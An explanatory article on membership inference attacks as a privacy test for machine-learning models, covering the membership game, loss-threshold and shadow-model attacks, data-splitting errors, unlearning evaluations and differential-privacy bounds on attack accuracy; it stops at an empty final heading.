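# Membership inference attacks as a privacy test: how they are set up, why chance-level accuracy is the target, and where that target fails

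## What does a membership inference attack test?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan or one customer's purchase history, was in a machine-learning model's training data. An outsider could use such an attack to expose people. Researchers and developers also run these attacks on their own models as a privacy test. They reason that a model reveals little about individuals if a capable attacker cannot tell who was in its data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes this as by far the most common way to audit the privacy of a machine-learning model. The usual passing mark is chance level, which means the attacker does no better than a coin flip.

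### Models, confidence and overfitting

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps so that the function performs better on a set of examples, called the training data. The model being tested is called the target model. Records in its training data are called members, and all other records are called non-members.

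Much of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. A classifier for chest X-rays might return a 78% probability of pneumonia. The probability it assigns to the correct answer is its confidence on that record. Training tries to reduce the loss, a penalty for error. For classifiers, the most common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence. If the patient does have pneumonia, a confidence of 0.78 gives a loss of about 0.25, and a confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01.

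Training lowers a model's loss on members, so the model is often slightly more confident about them than about comparable non-members. Most attacks exploit this difference. The simplest, from Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues' *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), classifies a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold.

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Yeom and colleagues define the amount of overfitting as the average loss on fresh records minus the average loss on training records, though many papers compare accuracy on the two sets instead. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) measured how this gap relates to leakage, using Google's cloud service to train classifiers that sort shoppers by purchasing style. With two styles, the classifier was right on 99.9% of training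 records and 98.4% of new ones, and only 50.5% of the attack's "member" guesses were correct. With 100 styles, accuracy on new records dropped to 65.9%, and 93.5% of the "member" guesses were correct. Overfitting does not explain all of this difference, because a model with 100 outputs also gives the attacker more information than a model with two.

Other results show more clearly that leakage and overfitting are distinct. One of the Amazon-trained models in the same study had a wider gap than its Google counterpart and still leaked less. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make an attack possible but is not required, because a malicious training algorithm can hide membership information in a model that performs almost equally well on training data and new data. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning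 Models*, found leakage without any malicious training, in ordinary models that did not overfit. Among 20,000 images of handwritten digits, they found 16 whose presence they could detect with over 90% precision in about 74% of the models. They attribute the leak to a record's unique influence, an effect on the model's outputs that no other record would have produced.

Unlike a classifier, which judges a record it is given, a generative model learns the overall pattern of its training data and produces new records of the same kind, such as images, text or artificial patient histories. There may be no correct label, and so no confidence in the sense above, but an attacker can use other signals, such as the likelihood that a language model assigns to a passage. For synthetic patient data, *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) describes attacks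 that look for regions where the model produces unusually many records, since such a cluster may come from a real patient's record in the training data.

### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a tester and an attacker. In the version that Carlini and colleagues use, it runs as follows:

1. The tester draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains the target model on it.
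2. The tester flips a fair coin. On heads, the tester picks a record from the training set. On tails, the tester draws a fresh record from the same population, one that is not in the training set.
3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, and can query the model and draw further records from the population.
4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

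Because both records come from the same population, the record alone gives no useful clue to how the coin fell, and any success above chance has to come through the model. In a stricter version, Yeom and colleagues draw the fresh record from the whole population, including members, so that the attacker gains nothing from knowing which records were likely to be sampled. In a large population, the two versions are practically the same.

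The game does not test for one kind of inference that many people would also consider a privacy harm. Suppose a model learns that a visible trait goes with a genetic disease. Anyone can then guess something about the genes of people with that trait, including people whose data the developer never had. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model can prevent this, because the correlation is a fact about the population. They ask instead what the model reveals about its members beyond what it reveals about everybody else, which is the extra risk a person takes on by contributing data.

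### What the attacker knows

An attack's result depends on what the tester allows the attacker to know. In the black-box setting, the attacker can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, as an ordinary user would. A white-box attacker also has the weights and can inspect the model's internal calculations. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, point out that a successful attack is more worrying the less it requires, which makes label-only attacks, where the attacker sees the predicted class but no probabilities, the most dangerous. When Shokri and colleagues applied this restriction to an attack on a purchase classifier, accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. That was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, because the model mislabelled members and non-members in different ways.

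Sources differ on how much access to the model's weights helps an attacker. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) holds that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, since the best strategy depends mainly on the loss. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, regard access to the weights as a larger threat, but leave it out of their tests as unrealistic for a carefully deployed model. That exclusion makes sense for a hospital that keeps its model behind an interface, but not for a developer who publishes the weights.

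The terms have slightly different meanings for synthetic data. A black-box attacker may have only the generated records, with no way to query the model, and a "partial black-box" attacker also has a reference dataset.

The attacker also needs the record in question, though a partial record can be enough. Knolle and colleagues blanked out most of the fields in emergency-department records, leaving basic information such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attacks generally became weaker, but some patients remained highly exposed. Most attackers are also assumed to have data similar to the training data. They can use it to build shadow models, which imitate the target but whose training records the attacker knows.

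### Why membership can be sensitive

An attacker who already holds a person's record can still learn something from its membership, depending on who is in the training data. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will benefit from immunotherapy. *Prediction of checkpoint inhibitor immunotherapy efficacy for cancer using routine blood tests* (Yoo, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, SCORPIO, which was trained on blood tests and clinical characteristics from 1,628 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, all of whom had cancer. Anyone who could establish that a person's record was in the training set would learn that the person had cancer, and probably where they had been treated. Knolle and colleagues did not attack SCORPIO. They also note that membership may be harmless when a model's data come from the general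 population.

Membership inference also matters even where membership itself is innocuous. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) calls it the simplest meaningful privacy attack, and hence the easiest way to notice that a worse attack may be possible, such as extracting whole training records. Yeom and colleagues give this idea some formal support by showing how to turn an attacker who can fill in a missing attribute better for members than for other people into a membership attacker. They found no equivalent result in the other direction, so successful membership inference does not by itself imply that the attacker can recover anything more.

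### From pooled DNA to trained models

The idea is older than its use on machine learning. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that the frequencies of genetic variants in a pool of people can reveal whether a particular person is in it. Genetic studies had been publishing these frequencies for their participants, on the assumption that pooling hid individuals. The test covers hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each one, it measures how far the person's own variant frequency (0, 0.5 or 1) is from the frequency in a reference population, and subtracts its distance from the frequency in the pool. For example, if the person's frequency is 1, the reference population's is 0.40 and the pool's is 0.41, the result is 0.60 minus 0.59, or 0.01 in favour of the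 person being in the pool. One position is too little evidence, but the average over the whole genome is detectably above zero if the person contributed. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, the method identified every contributor with no false positives.

The finding mattered because many studies compare people who have a disease (the case group) with a control group, and the test could show which group a person was in. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed aggregate files from its public databases on 25 August, four days before the paper appeared (NIH, 2008). It restored public access ten years later, according to *NIH reopens genomic database after investigating privacy concerns raised 10 years ago* in Becker's Hospital Review.

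Shokri and colleagues asked the same question about trained classifiers, where the attacker has no published statistics and can only query a model of unknown structure. Their attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against models trained by Google's service on 10,000 shopping records, and 74% against models trained by Amazon's service on the same number of records. It also exceeded 70% on a model trained on data about Texas hospital stays.

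### Scoring the attack

Testers usually train one target model and have the attacker judge many records, rather than training a new model for each coin flip. The non-members are records held out of training. Most attacks give each record a score and call it a member if the score passes a threshold. The table shows an invented attack on 100 members and 100 non-members at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Members called "member" | Non-members called "member" | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
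|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 2 | 91% | 59% |
| Medium | 60 | 20 | 75% | 70% |
| Loose | 90 | 60 | 60% | 65% |

At the medium threshold, the attack correctly labels 60 of the 100 members, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 60%. It wrongly labels 20 of the 100 non-members as members, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Precision is the share of "member" guesses that are right, here 60 out of 80. Balanced accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right when the two groups are equally large. Here the attack is right about 60 members and 80 non-members, or 140 out of 200. Some papers report the membership advantage, which is TPR minus FPR, here 40 percentage points.

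Precision depends on how common members are. If the same attack were run on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were members, it would still correctly identify 60 members, but it would also mislabel about 1,980 non-members as members, and precision would fall to 3%. TPR and FPR would not change, which is why Carlini and colleagues prefer them.

Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counted as half. Straight lines through the three points in the table give an AUC of about 0.75. Blind guessing produces equal TPR and FPR, a balanced accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.5. Calling everyone a member also gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it labels every member correctly and every non-member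 incorrectly.

### Four uses of the test

The most direct use of a membership inference attack is to audit a single model, as Knolle and colleagues did with diagnostic models for seven clinical datasets. Developers and researchers also use attacks to compare defences. Shokri and colleagues tested regularisation, which penalises large weights during training to limit overfitting. On a purchase classifier, a moderate penalty cut attack accuracy from 92% to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy from 66% to 72%. A stronger penalty cut attack accuracy to 53%, close to chance, but the model's accuracy fell to 63%.

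A third use is to test unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Unlearning may be used when someone asks for their data to be deleted and retraining from scratch is too expensive. If it worked, an attacker should no longer be able to tell those records from non-members. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, links membership inference to the analysis of unlearning.

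The fourth is to decide whether synthetic data are safe to release. A hospital that cannot share patient records may want to share artificial ones from a generative model, but it needs some assurance that these do not expose the real patients whose records trained the model. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* uses membership attacks to check this. It excludes attackers who have the model's weights, on the grounds that a data holder can easily withhold them.

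## How are the data split and the attacker trained?

To score an attack, a tester needs to know whether each record was in the target model's training data. The simplest way is to split a dataset before training, train the model on one part and hold out the other.

### A test on 50,000 records

Carlini and colleagues trained a target model on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and kept another 25,000 as non-members. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. A complete test on data of that size could run as follows.

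The tester divides the 50,000 photographs at random. If older photographs went into training and newer ones stayed out, the distribution shift would let an attacker separate the two groups by content even if the model leaked nothing. The tester then trains the target model on the 25,000 members.

Most attacks have a part that the attacker must fit to examples, such as a threshold or a small classifier, so the tester splits each group again. The attack-training set contains 12,500 members and 12,500 non-members with their membership labels, and the attacker uses it to learn how the target's outputs differ between the two groups. The attack-test set contains the other 12,500 members and 12,500 non-members, without labels. The attacker guesses whether each record is a member, and the tester counts the correct guesses. An attacker tested on the same records it learned from could score well by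 memorising the labels, which would reveal nothing about the model. With 25,000 guesses, a blind guesser would usually score within about 0.6 percentage points of 50%.

### The loss threshold

The simplest attack can work without the attack-training set. Yeom and colleagues set the threshold at the target's average training loss, which developers often publish with a model. To judge a record, the attacker then needs only that average, the record and its label, and one query to the model. If the average were 0.05, a photograph that the model classified correctly with 97% confidence (a loss of 0.03) would count as a member, and one classified correctly with 90% confidence (a loss of 0.11) would not. If the average is not available, the tester can choose a threshold on the attack-training set.

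Yeom and colleagues tried this on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of them members, and 69.4% of the "member" guesses were correct. The figure was 87.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, and 50.5% on handwritten digits, barely better than guessing. The attack caught more than 99% of members each time, but it also labeled many non-members as members. On CIFAR-10, it must have mislabeled about 44% of them.

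An even cruder attack labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise. Its true-positive rate is the model's accuracy on training data, and its false-positive rate is the model's accuracy on new data. Yeom and colleagues proved that its membership advantage is the difference between the two. The CIFAR-10 model that Carlini and colleagues trained had a difference of 8 percentage points, so this attack would reach a balanced accuracy of 54%. The loss-threshold attack reached about 60% on the same model, because the model's confidence differs between members and non-members even among photographs it classifies correctly.

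### The shadow-model attack

An outsider may have neither the average training loss nor any labelled members. Shokri and colleagues got round this with shadow models, for which the attacker knows the answers. Their attack has five steps:

1. **Split the attacker's data.** The attacker gathers records similar to the target's training data. For each shadow model, the attacker draws two sets of equal size with no records in common, one for training and one to leave out.
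2. **Train the shadow models.** The attacker trains each one in the same way as the target. If the target came from a cloud service that hides its methods, the attacker can use the same service.
3. **Record the outputs.** The attacker queries each shadow model with both of its sets and saves the list of class probabilities it returns for each record. Outputs for training records get the label "in", and the rest get the label "out".
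4. **Train the attack classifier.** The attacker trains a classifier to predict "in" or "out" from the probabilities. There is a separate one for each class, because a model's typical confidence varies from class to class.
5. **Apply it to the target.** The attacker sends the record in question to the target model and passes the output to the attack classifier for that record's class.

The attack-training set consists entirely of outputs from shadow models, and the attack-test set consists of the target's own members and non-members. The method relies on similar models behaving similarly when trained on similar data.

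Shokri and colleagues ran the attack on several datasets in 2016. The table gives their results for target models trained through Google's cloud service. They measured precision on equal numbers of members and non-members, so blind guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Records available | Target's training set | Shadow models | Target's accuracy on training / new records | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
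| Shopping histories, 100 styles | 197,324 | 10,000 | 20 | 99.9% / 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Texas hospital stays | 67,330 | 10,000 | 10 | 66.8% / 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Location check-ins in Bangkok | 5,010 | 1,200 | 60 | 100% / 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 70,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 98.4% / 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Census records, two income groups | 48,842 | 10,000 | 20 | 84.8% / 84.2% | 50.3% |

The paper reports a median "accuracy" of 94% against Google's shopping model and 74% against Amazon's, but in its detailed results these figures are the median precision across the 100 classes. It also gives the size of the location training set as both 1,200 and 1,600, and only the smaller number leaves enough records for the shadow models.

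The same researchers used 100 shadow models to attack CIFAR models that they had trained themselves. The attack's median precision fell from 78% to 71% on CIFAR-10 as the target's training set grew from 2,500 to 15,000 images. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 97% or above, even with 29,540 training images. The targets were heavily overfitted, which made them easy to attack, and they were poor classifiers by later standards. With the largest training sets, they correctly classified only 60% of new CIFAR-10 images and 20% of new CIFAR-100 images.

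Carlini and colleagues later repeated the earlier attacks on models that generalised much better. On CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy was 59.6% for the shadow-model attack and 59.4% for the loss threshold. On CIFAR-100, it was 74.5% for the shadow-model attack and 78.0% for the loss threshold. Training hundreds of shadow models helped the attacker very little on this measure, at least when they were used as Shokri and colleagues had proposed.

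### What if the attacker has no similar data?

Shadow models need training data, and an outsider may not have real records of the right kind. Shokri and colleagues tested substitutes on the shopping data, where the attack had 93.5% precision with real records. In one test, the attacker knew only how common each product was among shoppers and generated artificial shoppers by drawing each product independently. Precision dropped to 79.5%, but the attack still identified 99% of members.

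In another test, the attacker had no knowledge of the population and used the target model to generate records. The attacker started with a random record, changed some of its entries, and kept the change if the target became more confident that the record belonged to a chosen class. Each finished record took 156 queries on average. The attack's precision was 89.6%, but it identified only 53% of members. It did especially badly on classes with few training records, because the target was rarely confident enough about them to guide the search. Shokri and colleagues also expected the method to fail on high-resolution images, which have too many possible inputs to search.

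Real but inaccurate data worked better. When the researchers replaced 10% of the entries in the location records with random values, precision fell from 67.8% to 66.6%. With 20% replaced, it fell to 61.3%.

*ML-Leaks* (2018) replaced the many shadow models with one to reduce the computation the attack needs. The first version of its attack still assumes that the attacker has data from the same population as the target model's training data, and uses the same learning algorithm and training settings.

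### Separate or shared data for the shadow models

In the experiments of Shokri and colleagues, the target model shared no records with the shadow models, although the shadow models could share records with one another. This is the hardest case for the attacker, who knows the kind of data involved but has none of the target's training records. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, also keep the target's data separate from the shadow models' data. They train five shadow models, each on a random 80% of the attacker's training data.

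Keeping the data separate uses up records quickly. In the example with 50,000 photographs, the tester might set aside 12,500 of the held-out images for scoring and give the other 12,500 to the attacker. A shadow model would then train on 6,250 of the attacker's images and leave out the other 6,250. It would probably overfit more than a target trained on 25,000 images, and so imitate the target poorly.

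Carlini and colleagues avoided the shortage by drawing the shadow models' data from the whole dataset, including the target's members. They trained 256 shadow models on random halves, arranged so that each photograph was in the training data of exactly 128. The attacker can then compare the outputs for a photograph from models trained on it with those from models that were not, as likelihood-ratio scoring requires. Each CIFAR-10 model took about six minutes to train, so training all 256 one after another would take a little over a day.

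This design assumes that the attacker has the whole pool from which the target's training set was drawn, but doesn't know which records were used. Carlini and colleagues call this a strong assumption and say they made it mainly because some of the datasets were small. To check whether it had inflated their results, they repeated the attack on CINIC-10, which adds 210,000 images to CIFAR-10. They trained the target and each of 128 shadow models on 50,000 images. The attack succeeded equally often whether or not the shadow models' data overlapped with the target's, but it caught fewer members when the shadow models' images came from a different source.

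The equal split is not always possible when the target already exists. Carlini and colleagues also attacked publicly available classifiers trained on all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's official training images, which left only the 10,000 test images as non-members. They trained each shadow model on a random 50,000 of the 60,000 images, so each image was, on average, in the training data of 213 models and absent from 43. The attack still worked, even when the attacker guessed the target's design slightly wrong. Against one network, using a smaller or larger network from the same family for the shadow models reduced the share of members identified from 5% to 4%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

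### The shortcut in unlearning papers

Researchers who test unlearning often don't use shadow models. They treat the forget set, meaning the records to be unlearned, as members and a test set as non-members. They compute the unlearned model's loss on every record, then train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, to tell the two groups apart by their loss. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2024), which includes a literature review, found this to be the most common attack in papers on unlearning, and *Deep Unlearn* (2024) describes essentially the same method.

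When the loss is the only input, logistic regression amounts to a single threshold. Unlike in the attack of Yeom and colleagues, labelled examples determine both where the threshold lies and which side of it counts as "member". The choice of side can matter. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) tests SCRUB, an unlearning method that pushes a model away from its earlier answers on the forget set. In one experiment with 100 forgotten CIFAR-10 images, the attack was right 65% of the time before unlearning and 78% afterwards, because SCRUB had raised the error on the forgotten images so far that they stood out from images the model had never seen. An attacker who assumed that members always have low losses would have missed this.

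The code for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge, a competition announced in *Starting kit now available* (2023), includes a worked example. The forget set is a tenth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and half of the 10,000 official test images serve as non-members. For cross-validation, the code randomly splits the losses into one part for training the attacker and another for scoring it, repeats this ten times and averages the results. The attack was 57.9% accurate on the original model and 51.2% accurate after a simple unlearning method, which trained the model a little longer on the remaining training images. It was 50.2% accurate on a model retrained from scratch without the forget set.

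The organisers use the retrained model's score as the target, rather than exactly 50%, because imbalances between the two groups can shift that score. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* supports that choice. Its retrained CIFAR-10 models had never seen the forgotten images, yet their average scores were between 48.7% and 55.0%. The organisers also described their attack as a convenience and said they would score the actual entries by a different method.

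The split and the attacker's inputs vary between papers. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) uses a single split for its baseline attack, training the attacker on half of the forget and test sets and scoring it on the other half. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the logistic regression four numbers for each record: the loss, the highest class probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

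In its usual form, the shortcut assumes that the attacker already knows, for many records, whether the target was trained on them. A developer testing a model knows this, but an outsider normally would not. The attacker needs no outside data and trains no further models, which probably explains much of the shortcut's popularity. By comparison, the shadow-model attack that *Deep Unlearn* also ran required 64 trained models and ten unlearned versions of each.

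### Errors that spoil a split

Duplicates can put effectively the same record among both the members and the non-members. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's official test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's have near-duplicates in the training set. If such an image serves as a non-member, the model may treat it like a member, and the tester will mark the attacker's reasonable guess as wrong. Yeom and colleagues showed that if a fraction μ of the non-members are exact copies of training records, the membership advantage cannot exceed 1 − μ. With 10% exact copies, even a perfect attack would reach a balanced accuracy of only 95%. Near-duplicates should have a smaller effect, but they still make the model look more private than it is. The same thing can happen in medical data when scans of one patient appear in both groups, so the tester should divide the data by patient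 rather than by scan.

Plain accuracy is misleading when the numbers of members and non-members differ. If a model was trained on 50,000 images and the test uses 10,000 others as non-members, an attacker could call every image a member and be right 83% of the time. A classifier trained on such data will also tend to favour the more common answer. To correct for the imbalance, evaluators can draw equal numbers from each group or report balanced accuracy.

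A tester may also choose the attack's settings on the same records used to score it. Chen and colleagues tested an attack based on the model's confidence on a 100-class set of photographs. It was right 62.9% of the time with thresholds chosen using the target's true membership labels, and 56.0% with thresholds chosen on shadow models. Not all of that difference is an error, since thresholds that suit the shadow models may suit the target less well. Chen and colleagues deliberately use the higher figure as an estimate of the worst case, but an outsider without the true labels could not expect to reach it.

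The last error is to treat validation records, which developers use to choose settings or decide when to stop training, as clean non-members. These records do not adjust the model's weights directly, but if a developer keeps the version of the model that does best on them, their losses will tend to be lower than those of fresh records, and they will look more like members. This is a particular risk in unlearning because some algorithms take the validation set as an input, as *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes. A later version of SCRUB uses validation records to decide which saved copy of the model to keep. SCRUB's developers avoid the error by scoring the attack on separate test images.

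The example code from the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge is less careful. It passes the test images to the unlearning function as validation data, then uses the same images as non-members in the attack. The sample unlearning method ignores the validation data, so this does not affect the example's results. But if a competitor substituted a method that used the validation data and kept the rest of the code, the attack would be scored on non-members that had influenced the model.

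## Why is chance-level accuracy the target?

Chance-level accuracy is what an attacker would score if the model revealed nothing about which records were in its training data. In the membership game, the model is the attacker's only useful evidence. If it would behave the same way with or without the record, the attacker can only guess whether the record was used in training.

Chance-level accuracy is also meant to protect against attacks that reveal more than membership, such as reconstructing training records. In *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) argue that these attacks will fail if membership inference fails. Their argument requires every possible membership attack to fail, including ones that nobody has tried.

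### The best possible attack

Training usually involves randomness, so the same data can produce different models. "The same behaviour" therefore means that each outcome is as likely with the record as without it. Suppose a tester trains a model many times with one patient's scan and many times without it, and notes each model's confidence on that scan. The table shows invented results.

| Confidence on the scan | Models trained with it | Models trained without it |
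|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% |
| High | 60% | 40% |

The attacker sees one model's confidence and has to guess which column the model came from. The best strategy is to pick the column where that confidence level is more common, which means answering "member" when confidence is high and "non-member" otherwise. The TPR is then 60% and the FPR is 40%, so the balanced accuracy is 60%. If the two columns were identical, any strategy would have equal TPR and FPR, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

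Balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ × (TPR − FPR). The largest gap between TPR and FPR any strategy can produce is the total variation distance between the two columns. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns, here half of 10 + 10 + 20, or 20 percentage points. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore one half plus half the total variation distance. Mahloujifar and colleagues derive this formula for an attacker who knows every other training record. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) proves a corresponding result for records drawn at random.

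Membership advantage is TPR minus FPR. It is 0 for an attack at chance level, 1 for a perfect attack, and 0.2 in the example. Yeom and colleagues define it as twice the probability of winning the game, minus one, which gives the same number when the coin is fair. The best possible attacker's advantage equals the total variation distance.

This distance depends on what the attacker can see. Reducing a model's output, for example from a list of probabilities to a single predicted class, can shrink the distance but never increase it. An attacker with the weights can therefore do at least as well as one who sees only labels. Even if no label-only attacker can beat 50%, the model may still leak through its weights.

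The amount and variety of the data also matter. Aubinais and colleagues calculated how much any training procedure could leak when the population contains a limited number of distinct records. By their formula, if there are 101 equally common kinds of record and the training set contains 10,000 records, the best attacker's balanced accuracy is at most 52.5%, even if the developer publishes how many of each kind are in the training set. Each kind appears about 99 times, so an attacker learns little from the counts about whether one particular draw was included. The formula gives no such assurance for scans or long purchase histories, because almost all of them are unique. Aubinais and colleagues also proved that for some models that predict a continuous number, the best attack approaches perfect accuracy as the training error approaches zero.

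### The ceiling that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much the two columns can differ. A training procedure A satisfies it if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set R of possible models,

Pr[A(S) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) is in R] + δ.

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any outcome can become when one record changes, and δ (delta) allows a small departure from that limit. If both are zero, changing a record can't change the probability of any outcome, so no attacker can do better than chance. The most common way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which caps each record's effect on each training step and adds random noise.

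A ceiling on balanced accuracy follows in a few steps. Take δ as zero for now, and let R be the set of models for which the attacker would answer "member". The definition then gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR.

The same rule applies to the models for which the attacker would answer "non-member":

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR).

Adding the two lines gives

TPR + 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (FPR + 1 − TPR).

The left side is twice the balanced accuracy, and the bracket on the right is twice the balanced error. Balanced error is one minus balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is therefore at most e^ε times the balanced error, so it cannot exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

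| Epsilon | Highest possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved this ceiling in a form that includes δ. Their bound is tighter than the first such result, from Yeom and colleagues, which limited the membership advantage to e^ε − 1. At an epsilon of 0.5, the older formula allows a balanced accuracy of up to 82% and the newer one up to 62%. Above an epsilon of about 0.69, the older formula no longer rules out a perfect attack.

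With δ included, the ceiling becomes (e^ε + δ) / (1 + e^ε). Humphries and colleagues set δ to 0.00001 in their experiments, which raises the ceiling by at most 0.0005 percentage points. A small δ can still matter to individuals. A procedure that published each training record with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would satisfy the definition with an ε of zero and a δ of 0.0001, but with 10,000 training records it would expose one person on average. Researchers therefore usually choose a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

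The ceiling applies to all attackers, however much computing power they have, but real attacks may fall far short of it. It can also be much higher than a particular training method requires. Mahloujifar and colleagues analysed DP-SGD directly and found that, in one setting with an epsilon of 4, no attacker could have an advantage above about 0.36, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 68%. The general conversion from epsilon gave a limit of about 98%. Their figure assumes that the tester adds or removes a record. If the tester swaps one record for another, as in the definition above, the limit on the advantage doubles to 0.72, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 86%.

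A developer can therefore train with an epsilon of 8, see attacks score close to 50%, and still have almost no guarantee about the best attacker's average accuracy. The inequality also gives a lower bound on epsilon when an attack succeeds.

### When the training records are related

The ceiling limits what an attacker can learn from the presence of one record. It limits anyone's ability to tell members from non-members only if the two groups come from the same population and each record is drawn independently, conditions that people often overlook. Humphries and colleagues studied what happens when these conditions don't hold.

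Suppose a city has several hospitals, and one of them trains a model on its own patients. An attacker then tries to tell those patients from patients of the other hospitals. Differential privacy hides the effect of any one patient, but thousands of others from the same hospital also shape the model, and they may share features with that patient. A worst-case bound on the attacker's accuracy requires applying the definition once for each record, which replaces e^ε with e^(nε) for n records. With 10,000 records and an ε of 0.01, the exponent is 100, and the bound is practically 100%.

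In their most extreme test, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide US census records into two dissimilar groups, then trained on 10,000 records from one group and took the non-members from the other. Standard attacks were almost perfectly accurate at an epsilon of 1 or more, although accuracy at an epsilon of 1 cannot exceed 73.1% when records are independent. The attacks had no information about how the researchers had divided the data.

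In a milder test, the researchers varied the share of men in the training set, kept equal numbers of men and women among the non-members, and deleted the gender column before training. An attacker did about as well against a model trained with an epsilon of 0.01 on women only as against a model trained without differential privacy on a balanced set. For independent records, an epsilon of 0.01 would limit every attacker to 50.25% accuracy.

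Natural differences between members and non-members had similar effects. With heart patients from four hospitals, attacks did better when the members came from one hospital and the non-members from the other three than when the researchers shuffled all the patients together. The same happened with pupils from two Portuguese schools and with two sets of census records that different research teams had prepared. The increase was smaller for Texas hospital stays, where the members came from one health region.

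Humphries and colleagues stress that these results don't mean differential privacy is broken. The attacks may largely be detecting which group a record came from. In the gender experiment, the models were about as accurate on fresh records with the same gender mix as on their own training records, especially at low epsilon, so an attack based on loss would probably misclassify many of those fresh records as members. Detecting the group is still a privacy problem if nearly everyone in it was in the training data. A hospital that tests its model on a random split of its own patients could therefore measure attack accuracy near 50%, while an outsider could do much better at telling those patients from patients elsewhere.

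### How 50% became a goal

Researchers developing defences had adopted the target by 2018. In *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) wrote that "membership privacy is maximum when the membership inference accuracy is 50%". Their method alternates between training an attack model to distinguish the classifier's training records from a reference set and training the classifier to classify well while making the attack fail. Ideally, this continues until the attack is no more accurate than random guessing.

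On a 100-class shopping dataset, Nasr and colleagues' defence reduced attack accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6% and lowered the classifier's own accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On Texas hospital stays, it reduced attack accuracy from 63% to 51% and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4.4 points. Nasr and colleagues note that a model whose output ignores its input would easily defeat the attack but would be useless. Researchers therefore have to report both the attack's accuracy and the classifier's. On the shopping data, a standard penalty on large weights protected about as well as the new method, but the classifier was right only 32.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the new method.

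The defence's theoretical guarantee depends on training against the strongest possible attack. In practice, it is trained against one neural network that receives the record, its label and the classifier's output, so attack accuracy near 50% shows that the defence works against that network and others like it.

Papers on unlearning set the same goal for the forget set. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as "ideally reducing their success rate to that of flipping a coin". Some evaluators, including the organisers of the NeurIPS 2023 challenge, aim for the score of a retrained model instead.

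Attacks on synthetic data often use distances rather than confidence. *Synthetic Survival Data Generation for Heart Failure Prognosis Using Deep Generative Models* (2025) measures how far each real record is from the nearest synthetic one and labels the closer half as members. It reports the attack's accuracy and states that "values approaching 0.5 indicate strong privacy protection". A single, simple attack can't support that conclusion, because a generator could produce only records that are far from every real one and still reveal something about the real records in another way.

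### What counts as chance

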